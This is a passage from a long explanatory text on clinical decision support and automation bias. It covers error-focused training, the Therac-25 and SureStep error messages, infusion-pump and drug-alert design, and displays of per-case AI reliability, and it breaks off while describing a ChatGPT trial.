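The evidence is mixed on whether experienced clinicians need less training on the system's errors. One of the most striking results comes from a very small study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 clinicians and medical students decided whether children needed referral for an autism evaluation. The software marked sentences in each child's notes that matched the official criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis based on the number of matches. Each participant judged two cases with the software and two without.

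| Participants | Correct when the software was right | Correct when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 11 of 16 decisions | 0 of 4 decisions |
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 decisions | 4 of 6 decisions |

"Training" here means medical education. Nobody in the study had training on the software or formal education in AI. Participants who had finished their medical training seemed better at resisting wrong suggestions, but no better at using correct ones. But the right-hand column contains only ten decisions. If medical training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

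In one case, the researchers accidentally left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six participants who saw that suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who worked without the software. Participants were also about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right, so trainers can't rely on people to notice what they need to learn.

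Other recent studies also found that experience offers some protection against wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI output lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that further radiology training was markedly protective, although all 20 participants were residents.

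It is less clear whether experience makes clinicians more likely to reject good advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) found that medical students were the most likely to be misled by wrong advice and to keep a wrong diagnosis despite good advice, while clinicians with at least 11 years' experience were the least likely to do either. Leroy and colleagues' results hint that experienced clinicians are more likely to reject good advice. A hospital can't safely assume that senior staff need only encouragement to use the system, or that junior staff need only warnings, so both should practise with right and wrong outputs.

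### A one-hour session for one score

For example, a training session on the Hillside sepsis score could use eight real cases from the hospital, with the names removed, for a small group of ward nurses and physicians. Nobody has tested this exact session, but each part has some support in the studies above.

The trainer spends the first five minutes explaining that the score will be wrong in half of the session's cases, far more often than on the ward, because the session is for practising on errors. Without this explanation, staff might leave trusting the score far too little.

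Each case takes about five minutes. Participants first read the chart without the score and write down whether they suspect sepsis. They then see whether the score gave a warning, make a final decision and name the finding that settled it. The trainer gives the correct answer, says whether the score was right, and explains how often it is right in similar patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends several of these elements, including an independent first assessment, a check for contradictions and simulations with deliberately wrong advice. Participants are asked for the decisive finding because a student can open every reading without taking anything in.

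| Case | Score | Correct answer | Main point of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pneumonia, clearly unwell | Warning | Sepsis | The score can prompt an early examination. |
| 2. On drugs that suppress the immune system, newly confused, no fever | No warning | Sepsis | The score misses more than half of sepsis cases in these patients. |
| 3. Six hours after a hip operation, fast pulse | Warning | No sepsis | Only 1 warning in 20 is right in the first 24 hours after surgery. |
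| 4. Urinary infection, looks fairly well | Warning | Sepsis | A patient's appearance isn't a good enough reason to dismiss a warning. |
| 5. On drugs that suppress the immune system, tired after a bad night | No warning | No sepsis | These patients need an assessment, but many don't have sepsis. |
| 6. Ordinary medical patient, rapid breathing | No warning | Sepsis | The score also misses about 1 in 3 sepsis cases in other patients. |
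| 7. Twelve hours after bowel surgery, falling blood pressure | Warning | Sepsis | A warning after surgery is usually false, but still calls for an examination. |
| 8. Asthma attack, fast pulse | Warning | No sepsis | About 3 in 4 ordinary warnings are false. |

The cases include both misses and false alarms, because the Berlin students who practised on one kind of failure remained vulnerable to the other. Cases 5 and 7 stop participants from applying a rule automatically. For example, a nurse who had seen only case 3 might conclude that warnings after surgery never matter.

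The first error comes in case 2, once participants have seen how the score works. Starting with a long run of correct answers would be a poor choice, since Dratsch's team used one to make their simulated mammography system credible, as Sánchez notes. Beyond that, the order is probably not critical. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a 2023 review, reports a study in which the order of right and wrong suggestions didn't affect whether physicians accepted later ones. Mixing the cases is still sensible, so that nobody can guess the answer from the pattern.

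After 45 minutes, participants spend ten minutes on the kinds of cases they got wrong, using new patients so that they can't rely on remembering the answer. In the last five minutes, everyone opens the label from the score's screen and finds out how to report an error.

New staff need the same session before they start using the score. After a software update, the trainer should check the cases against the new version and replace any that no longer show a typical error.

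## Writing error messages and alerts

Even well-trained operators usually encounter a system's errors while a patient is waiting, and their response depends partly on a short on-screen message. These messages should be easiest to write for detected faults, because the device has already found something wrong. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is the best-documented case of a manufacturer writing them very badly.

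Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

### The Therac-25 from the operator's seat

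The operator positioned the patient in a shielded room, then went to a terminal outside and typed in the prescription, including the type of beam, its energy and the dose. Early users had complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy existing values with the return key. Pressing return several times in quick succession would complete the form.

When the machine detected a fault, it went into either a "treatment suspend", which required the operator to reset the whole machine, or a "treatment pause", from which the operator could resume up to five times by pressing P for "proceed". Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual didn't mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. *Medical Devices*, a later version of Leveson and Turner's account, adds that AECL had expected to use the messages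 only during its own development work.

Most stops were harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days, which staff attributed to doses that were too low. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. She had also been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

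On 26 July 1985, in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiotherapy machine stopped five seconds into a woman's treatment for cervical cancer. The display showed an "H-tilt" error, "no dose" and a treatment pause. The operator pressed P to proceed, which was normal practice, and the machine stopped again. After four restarts and a fifth pause, it suspended the treatment. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. The woman had felt a burning, tingling shock in her hip. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads (an old unit of radiation dose), compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

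In one of the accidents at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, on 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription was for electrons. She noticed, changed the entry to "e", pressed return through the other fields and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet on the side of the machine described the code as a "dose input 2" error. The dose monitor showed a large underdose, 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. In her experience such stops had been only an inconvenience, so she pressed P to proceed.

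The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key. He then felt a shock in his arm. The operator couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. Nobody at the clinic understood the message, and staff treated other patients on the machine for the rest of the day. He died of complications five months later.

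Engineers from AECL couldn't reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic started using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another man, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom was working, and she heard him moaning and rushed into the room. He died three weeks later.

### What the messages did and didn't cause

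A software fault caused the first burst of radiation in Tyler, which was over before any message could appear, so better wording couldn't have prevented it. The machine needed a beam current about 100 times stronger for X-rays than for electrons, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the X-ray beam. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, and the software checked for changes to the prescription only during the first part of that time. If an operator corrected the beam type quickly, the machine could keep its X-ray settings while the filter moved out of the way for electron treatment.

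An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug but never injured anyone. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his clinic's Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. The students edited prescriptions in unusual ways, which triggered the bug, but separate hardware circuits stopped the beam from turning on. In the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software for this protection, and its 1983 safety analysis had excluded software errors.

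The messages caused harm after the first burst. In the first Tyler accident, in March, they gave the operator no reason to check on the patient and let her continue by pressing a single key, so he was probably exposed to the beam twice. In Hamilton the operator restarted the beam four times. The uninformative code also made the first Tyler accident harder to investigate. An AECL technician later testified that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low. If the clinic had known this in March, it would have had a much stronger reason to suspect an overdose, though AECL's assurances also misled staff.

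The dose reading was arguably worse than the code. The radiation had exceeded the range that the measuring chambers could record, and the software did not warn that they were saturated. Even the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, measured about 804 rads when he recreated the fault, before he realised that the chamber was saturated and the true figure was above 4,000. The operator therefore saw a code for the fault the software had detected and, on the same screen, a plausible but wrong dose that it had not flagged, which made a massive overdose look like an underdose.

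Canadian regulators had recognised the danger of the one-key restart before the Tyler accidents. In November 1985 they asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after any dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three. The lower limit would have made no difference in the March accident at Tyler, where the operator pressed P only once.

### An error code for very high blood sugar

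The SureStep, a blood glucose meter from the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary LifeScan, had a similar problem. Its operators were mostly patients testing themselves at home, though some hospitals also used it. The meter should have displayed "HI" at 500 mg/dL or above, a level that can be fatal if untreated. The FDA (1998) warned that meters made before August 1997 might display "Er 1" instead. The FDA had received reports of two people with very high blood sugar who died after they repeatedly got the error message and delayed seeking medical care.

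Most people would take "Er 1" to mean a problem with the meter or the test strip, and try again. The FDA couldn't advise them to stop using the meter, because not testing at all was far more dangerous. It told them to compare the blue dot on the test strip with the colour chart on the bottle, and to contact a health professional immediately if the dot was at least as dark as the chart. LifeScan replaced the meters for free and, in the meantime, sent customers a warning sticker that explained the code.

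The FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* records LifeScan's guilty plea to a misdemeanour involving the sale of an adulterated and misbranded device. LifeScan and its parent company agreed to pay $30.35 million to settle civil claims, without admitting liability. Two LifeScan scientists who had brought the civil case as whistleblowers in October 1997 received about $6.25 million of the settlement. HospiMedica's *Manufacturer of Defective Glucose Monitors Pleads Guilty* (2000) puts the criminal fine at $29.4 million, as does Good Jobs First's penalty database. HospiMedica also mentions a problem with test strips, so the penalties weren't for the error code alone. LifeScan later agreed to pay another $45 million to settle a class action on behalf of up to 400,000 users, according to Clinica's *LifeScan to pay $45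 million to settle lawsuit*.

A later LifeScan meter, the OneTouch VerioIQ, failed in a similar way. According to the recall entry at RegDataLab, it shut off and returned to set-up mode when glucose was above 1,023 mg/dL, instead of displaying "EXTREME HIGH GLUCOSE". In all these devices, the display was least helpful when the patient was in the most danger. Tests of a device's messages should therefore include values at and beyond its measurement limits, even if such values are rare.

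### The parts of a usable message

An operator who sees a fault message needs to know what failed, what state the patient is in, what to do now and whether it is safe to continue. Neither code gave that information.

| Part | "Malfunction 54" | "Er 1" |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | "Dose input 2", on a separate sheet | An unspecified error |
| State of the patient | A reading that suggested an underdose | Nothing |
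| What to do now | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whether it is safe to continue | "Treatment pause", which suggested that it was | Nothing |

The patient's state is probably the easiest part for a designer to leave out, because a device that has just failed often can't measure it. In that case the message should make clear that the patient may be in danger and that the reading is unreliable. A better version of Malfunction 54 might read:

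> DOSE ERROR. THE BEAM IS OFF.  
> The patient may have received far too much radiation, or too little. Do not rely on the dose reading.  
> Go to the patient now, then call the physicist.  
> Do not restart. The physicist must check the machine before anyone uses it again.

This message is no more specific about the fault than the old one, because the code meant only "too much or too little" and anything more precise would have been a guess. The code number can still appear in small print for the technician.

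The last instruction also requires a change to the machine. If P still worked, an operator who had pressed it thousands of times would probably press it again before finishing the first line of the message. The software should force a full reset, as the Canadian regulators wanted, and preferably require the physicist to unlock the machine.

Even this message would fail if it appeared 40 times a day. Harmless stops need a message that looks clearly different, and the manufacturer should fix whatever keeps causing them. If the software can't tell a harmless stop from a dangerous one, operators have to treat every stop as dangerous, which a busy clinic could hardly do. That is a good reason not to sell the machine in that condition.

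### A pump with no fault to report

Some dangerous errors never trigger a message. A patient-controlled painkiller pump delivers a dose of a drug such as morphine when the patient presses a button. On one widely used model, the Abbott Lifecare 4100, a nurse first had to enter the drug's concentration. Vicente (2000), in *Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety*, explains that in two of the pump's three configurations the screen initially showed 0.1 mg/ml, although common concentrations of morphine were 1.0 and 5.0 mg/ml. The pump used the entered value to work out how much liquid to deliver, so

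dose delivered = dose intended × (actual concentration / entered concentration).

A nurse who accepted 0.1 mg/ml by mistake would give a patient 10 times the intended dose from a 1.0 mg/ml supply, and 50 times from a 5.0 mg/ml supply. Several deaths had been reported. The pump didn't sound an alarm, because 0.1 mg/ml was a valid concentration.

Vicente, Laura Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto redesigned the pump's screens. Their version had fewer steps, an overview of the nurse's progress, better feedback, and clearer labels and messages, and it made mistakes easier to correct. They first tested it with 12 student nurses, who each programmed six tasks on a computer simulation of each design. The students were faster with the new design, reported less mental effort and made fewer errors. The evidence on errors was fairly weak because the difference was significant only on a one-sided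 test.

A later experiment was a harder test of the new design, because the professional nurses had used the old one for more than five years on average and the new one for only half an hour. In *Human Factors Engineering Can Improve Patient Safety*, Vicente reports that they made no errors entering the concentration with the new design but made some with the old one. The new design also cut the maximum number of screens from 27 to 12. The researchers changed everything at once, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from clearer messages and how much from fewer steps.

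A reply to Vicente in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2000) argued that designing this error away was almost impossible, because the nurse has to enter the right concentration whatever number the pump shows first, and some nurses will inevitably get it wrong. This is a fair objection to claims that better screens can eliminate the error, but the starting value still affects how serious the error is. If the pump started at 5.0 mg/ml, a nurse who accepted that value for a 1.0 mg/ml supply would give a fifth of the intended dose. That patient would be in pain and would probably complain, whereas a patient given 50 times the intended dose might stop breathing. A blank field would be better still, because the nurse would have no starting value to accept by mistake.

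Vicente argued that pressing a button shows nothing about what someone has looked at or thought about. This was a reply to people who defended the pump by saying that confirming the value was an active decision, which ensured that nurses looked at it. Vicente's point also applies to the P key on the Therac-25 and to the button a physician clicks to dismiss a drug alert.

### How often clinicians override alerts

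Unlike a fault message, which reports a problem with the software, a drug alert warns of a possible problem with the order, and it is often wrong. Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a December 2025 review, cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* also mentions rates above 90%, but adds that decision-support systems have cut medication errors in hospitals by as much as 81%. Alerts can evidently be valuable even when clinicians override most of them.

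These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing why clinicians override alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) gives some clues. The alerts were for common painkillers such as ibuprofen, and appeared only for patients with a gene variant that slows the breakdown of some of these drugs. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) between 2020 and 2024, far below the usual rate for interaction alerts.

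Overrides depended heavily on the patient's history. When the patient had a previous painkiller of this type on record, prescribers overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60%). They overrode 37 of the remaining 949 (4%). Prescribers most likely saw little point in a warning about a drug that the patient had already taken without obvious trouble, but tolerating a drug for a while doesn't rule out harm later.

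The override rate also varied by specialty: 4% in emergency care, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology. Differences between patients may explain much of this, since rheumatologists treat many people who have taken these painkillers for years. The overall rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign that prescribers were growing more tired of the alerts. This is only one kind of alert, but it suggests alert fatigue isn't inevitable when alerts are few and specific.

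### False alarms, misses and silence

False alarms and misses affect different parts of an operator's behaviour. False alarms make operators respond less readily to warnings (the cry-wolf effect). Operators who have seen a system miss problems learn not to assume that all is well when there is no alert, so they keep looking for problems themselves, as the Berlin students did after their aid missed faults.

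The effects can overlap, because a nurse who concludes from a few errors that a system is bad may ignore its warnings and also stop trusting that no warning means no problem.

Because of these effects, a more sensitive alert doesn't necessarily protect more patients. Suppose Hillside Hospital lowers the threshold of its invented sepsis score:

| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1,500 | 3,000 |
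| Sepsis cases with a warning | 300 | 390 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 20% | 13% |
| Sepsis cases without a warning | 180 | 90 |
| Share of warnings that nurses act on | 80% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases found through a warning | 240 | 234 |

The last two rows assume that nurses act on true and false warnings equally often. If they act on 60% of warnings instead of 80%, six fewer patients get help because of a warning, despite the 1,500 extra warnings. With the lower threshold, only 1% of patients without a warning have sepsis, compared with 1.7% before, so the absence of a warning is more reliable. But if nurses therefore examine those patients less carefully, they may miss more of the 90 who do have sepsis.

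The 60% is invented, and a real hospital would have to measure its own figure. A vendor's sensitivity figure can't include this effect, because it is based on the warnings the system gives, not the ones staff act on.

### Redesigning drug alerts

Better design can help even if the rules behind the alerts stay the same. In *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014) redesigned drug alerts and tested them in simulated prescribing scenarios. They expected the new alerts to be easier to use, reduce prescribers' workload and lead to fewer prescribing errors. Errors fell significantly, but Russ said in a press release from the Indiana University School of Medicine (2014) that the number of errors "remains too high" and that the team would next study how prescribers make decisions when they encounter an alert.

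*Reducing prescribing errors through creatinine clearance alert redesign* (2015) applied the same approach to alerts about kidney function, which affects the safe dose of many drugs. Fourteen physicians, two nurse practitioners and four pharmacists each tried the original and redesigned alerts in two sessions. The researchers balanced the order of the sessions so that practice alone couldn't favour the new design. Simulations like these are good for comparing two versions of an alert, but they can't show whether the benefit lasts once prescribers have seen the new version several hundred times.

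Many alerts in use could clearly be improved. *Reliability, ease of use and usefulness of I-MeDeSA*, a study of seven electronic systems in Australia, concluded that the country's drug alerts needed significant redesign to meet the principles of good warning design. *Alerts for community pharmacist-provided medication therapy management* found that pharmacists' alerts often fell short in how they ranked and worded problems and offered corrective actions. Both studies graded alerts against a checklist, which takes little effort and finds faults but doesn't show that fixing them will prevent errors.

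Counting only how many alerts people open can be misleading, because they may open more alerts without correcting significantly more prescriptions. The randomised trial *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians’ Prescription* compared two ways of arranging alerts on the ordering screen. Participants opened an average of 7.1 alerts with the first layout and 4.35 with the second, and they rejected fewer with the first. But they corrected 2.9 prescriptions with the first layout and 2.33 with the second, which wasn't a significant difference.

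Ranking alerts by severity is a common recommendation. The checklist in *Human factors principles in medication decision support* advises showing the most severe alert first when one order triggers several, and showing alerts while the clinician is still placing the order. Putting the most severe alert first is sensible because people who expect to dismiss a list may not read to the end. But it works only if the top-ranked alerts are about problems that are both serious and real. The hospital in Leuven labelled its top alerts "very severe", but prescribers still overrode 88% of them because so many were about patients who were only switching from one anticoagulant to another.

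For those patients, a better rule would compare the actual dates of the two drugs and interrupt the prescriber only if they overlap. The alert could then say exactly what is wrong:

> Two blood thinners overlap from Wednesday: apixaban (new order) and rivaroxaban (no stop date). Together they can cause serious bleeding.
>
> Stop rivaroxaban | Cancel apixaban | Keep both and give a reason

This alert follows the same plan as the rewritten Therac-25 message. It names the problem and the danger to the patient, and lets the prescriber fix the order without leaving the alert. It also gives the stop date as the reason for the warning, so a prescriber who knows the patient has already stopped rivaroxaban can correct the record.

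Other alerts appear at the wrong time or to the wrong person, and rewording them will not help. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission, and nurses could not act from the alert itself. Another, a reminder to check home medications, was meant for clinicians admitting a patient to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Anyone who plans to rewrite an alert should first check who sees it, when they see it, and whether they can act on it.

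### Fewer alerts and missed harm

Switching alerts off is the quickest way to reduce alert fatigue, but it also removes some useful alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. Alerts fell by 75%, to about 12 per admission, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

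If all four important alerts are among the remaining 12, one alert in three now matters. If the centre had removed alerts at random, only one important alert per admission would be left. The lower alert volume and better acceptance don't show how close the centre came to either result.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Suppose a hospital keeps U useful alerts and removes u useful ones along with the useless ones. If clinicians act on a share r₀ of useful alerts before the change and r₁ afterwards, the change in the number they act on is

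gain = (r₁ − r₀) × U − r₀ × u.

For example, a hospital might have 1,000 alerts a month, 80 of them useful, and prescribers might act on 30% of the useful ones, which is 24. If the hospital removes 750 alerts, including 10 useful ones, prescribers need to act on more than 34% of the remaining 70 useful alerts to exceed the original 24. If they act on half, they act on 35 useful alerts a month.

This count gives all harms equal weight. If the 10 lost alerts concerned fatal allergic reactions and the others mostly nausea, the hospital would have made a bad exchange. An alert that is seldom right may be worth keeping if the harm is severe and checking takes a few seconds. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024), for instance, describes how King Abdulaziz Medical City in Saudi Arabia upgraded its system specifically to prevent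 overrides of severe allergy alerts.

A hospital can often avoid much of the trade-off by improving the rule. In the Leuven review of 8,159 overridden anticoagulant alerts, the patient was actually on both drugs in 88 cases. Switching off these alerts would have spared prescribers all 8,159 interruptions, but it would also have removed the warning in those 88 cases and in any case where the prescriber heeded it. A rule that used accurate stop dates could have removed up to 8,071 interruptions and kept all 88 useful warnings. The stop dates in the record have to be right for this to work, so somebody needs to check a sample of them first.

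Alerts are easier to adjust before clinicians have learned to ignore them. At Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, staff from several professions evaluated the drug-alert software and adapted its settings before introducing it (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*). A hospital with an existing system can keep a retired rule running for a few months, logging each alert without displaying it. A pharmacist can then review the logged cases for harm, and the hospital can restore the alert if any of them mattered.

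Prescribers also need to know which alerts the hospital has switched off. A physician who has seen a warning about a pair of drugs for years may reasonably take its absence to mean that the combination is safe for this patient, when the software no longer displays that warning for any patient.

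## Showing how reliable a single recommendation is

An alert usually looks the same whether its score is far above the threshold or barely past it. A label gives error rates for groups of patients, but a physician treating one patient wants to know how likely a particular recommendation is to be wrong. Several methods estimate the uncertainty of a single output, but with any of them a wrong answer can look just as reliable as a correct one.

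A hypothetical system looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. A hospital tests it on 1,000 images, including 100 from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to leave their beds.

| Type of image | Images | System right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Fixed machine | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Portable images make up a tenth of the total but account for 40 of the 100 errors. The overall accuracy of 90% is therefore far too high an estimate of reliability for any single portable image.

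### Calibrated scores

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is correct. For example, nine in ten outputs with a score of 90% should be correct. To test this, a hospital sorts past outputs into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of outputs that were correct.

Raw scores need this test because they come from the model's internal calculations rather than its past accuracy. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network's score typically comes from its last layer, which produces a set of probabilities, while a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) averages the probabilities from its trees. If outputs with a score of 95% are right only 80% of the time, the developer can have the software display 80% instead.

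A calibrated score can still be useless for a particular patient. If the X-ray system displayed 90% beside every image, the score would be calibrated, because 900 of the 1,000 outputs are right. A calibrated system can also make confident errors. Of 1,000 outputs with a perfectly calibrated score of 98%, 20 will be wrong, and the score can't show which ones.

There is little evidence on how clinicians use these scores. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only two studies that tested the effect of showing clinicians the system's certainty. In one, performance improved overall but fell when the system displayed high certainty.

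Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report a similar result. They asked 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images with help from an AI system that was right about 81% of the time. Confidence scores below 90% reduced trust and agreement and made clinicians take longer. With scores of 90% or more, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with unscored advice. This last result is shaky because, in the same analysis, a much larger drop of 8.7 points for low scores is oddly given as statistically insignificant. The clinicians also always saw the unscored advice first.

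Expressing uncertainty in words instead of numbers may not help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which people given hedged answers were less confident and less likely to accept advice, but no more accurate. General disclaimers have much the same problem.

### Performance on similar cases

Local reliability is how often the system was right on earlier cases like the present one. For the X-ray system, the display could be very simple:

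> This is a portable X-ray. The system was right on 60 of the last 100 portable X-rays at this hospital. Read the image yourself before using this result.

The difficulty is deciding which cases count as similar. A hospital that already knows about the portable machines can define the group by hand. Behzad and colleagues used software to find groups. They marked each prediction from an income model as right or wrong, then trained a decision tree to tell the two apart. Each end point of the tree was a group of similar people, and the display gave the share of that group for whom the model had been right. The tree was only a modest guide to errors, identifying right and wrong predictions correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

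*Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) defines similar cases as those with nearly the same confidence score. This is easy to compute, but it wouldn't separate portable from fixed X-rays if both had the same scores.

Small groups are a problem with any definition. If the system was right on 60 of 100 portable images, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 50% to 69%. If the hospital had only ten such images and the system was right on six, the interval would run from 31% to 83%. Cabitza's remedy is to combine the local result with the overall one. A simple version is

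smoothed reliability = (k + m × p) / (n + m),

where the system was right on k of n local cases, p is its overall accuracy, and m is how many cases' worth of weight the overall figure gets. With six right out of ten, p = 0.9 and m = 10, the result is 75%. Smoothing keeps a few unlucky cases from making the system look terrible, but here it also makes a real weakness look milder. It would be safer to display the number of cases as well, so that operators can see how thin the evidence is.

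### Who took part in the 272-person study

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend showing physicians an AI system's local reliability, which is its performance on similar cases. They base this on a study with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating the system's performance. Showing local reliability improved decisions, but stating overall accuracy didn't.

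For the underlying study, Behzad and colleagues recruited US adults, not clinicians specifically, through Prolific, an online research panel. In a non-medical task, participants read a few facts about a Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the cases.

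| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Advice and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without advice. That comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the group without advice separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Compared with advice alone, showing accuracy on similar people added 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

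The most important cases are those in which the AI was confident and wrong. The researchers chose the cases so that for half of the wrong suggestions, both the confidence score and the local reliability (the AI's accuracy on similar people) were misleadingly high. In the original study, seeing local reliability raised the odds that a participant would accept one of these suggestions by 88% compared with advice alone, and seeing a confidence score nearly tripled the odds. Local reliability may therefore be the less harmful of the two, but the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. These data don't support Gurney and colleagues' claim that local reliability was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

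Low figures on the similar-people display cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 45%, and low confidence scores cut them by 39%. Such displays therefore help to the extent that wrong suggestions receive low figures, and a hospital should measure how often they do before switching one on.

### Agreement between models

Another way to estimate reliability is to run several models on the same case and count how many agree. This works even for commercial software whose inner workings the hospital can't see. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to look for bleeding in the brain and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared detector on 2,919 scans.

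| Agreement with the detector | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 91% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 65% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, since it accompanied 454 of the detector's 592 errors. But in the other 138, almost a quarter, all five models made the same mistake as the detector. Most of these scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked a lot like one. If the same features mislead all six models, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent models would be.

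Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that this happened more often with more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Results may differ for medical questions, but there is no obvious reason to expect fewer shared errors.

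A single model's answers for the same patient can also be compared with each other. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, built a model that suggests the cause of hoarseness from recordings of a patient's voice. They ran it on each of a patient's three standard recordings and on every combination of them, which usually gave seven readings. Clinicians saw a card with the most common answer, the number of readings for each answer, and a short rationale. All seven readings can agree on a wrong answer, and Hou and colleagues point out that agreement measures stability and isn't a calibrated probability.

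Thirty-two ear, nose and throat clinicians each judged 25 patients without the card, then reviewed their answers with it one to two weeks later. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% overall. It increased by 14.7 points when the model was right and fell by 8.7 points when the model was wrong, and Hou and colleagues saw no clear sign that clinicians were accepting the advice selectively. The card showed several things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of the agreement count, but the count didn't stop the model's wrong answers from lowering clinicians' accuracy.

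Hou and colleagues also designed an alert that appears if at least two in seven readings indicate a cancer or a precancerous lesion, even if another answer is more common. The clinicians didn't see this alert. In the test set, it caught 30 of the 35 patients with these conditions, compared with 26 when only the most common answer counted. It also raised more false alarms, reducing specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%.

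### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

The best evidence that a sign of doubt can help physicians comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted June 2026), a randomised trial in Pakistan. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

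The control group saw only the recommendations. When physicians in the other group opened a recommendation, they also saw two cues: a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating of that recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

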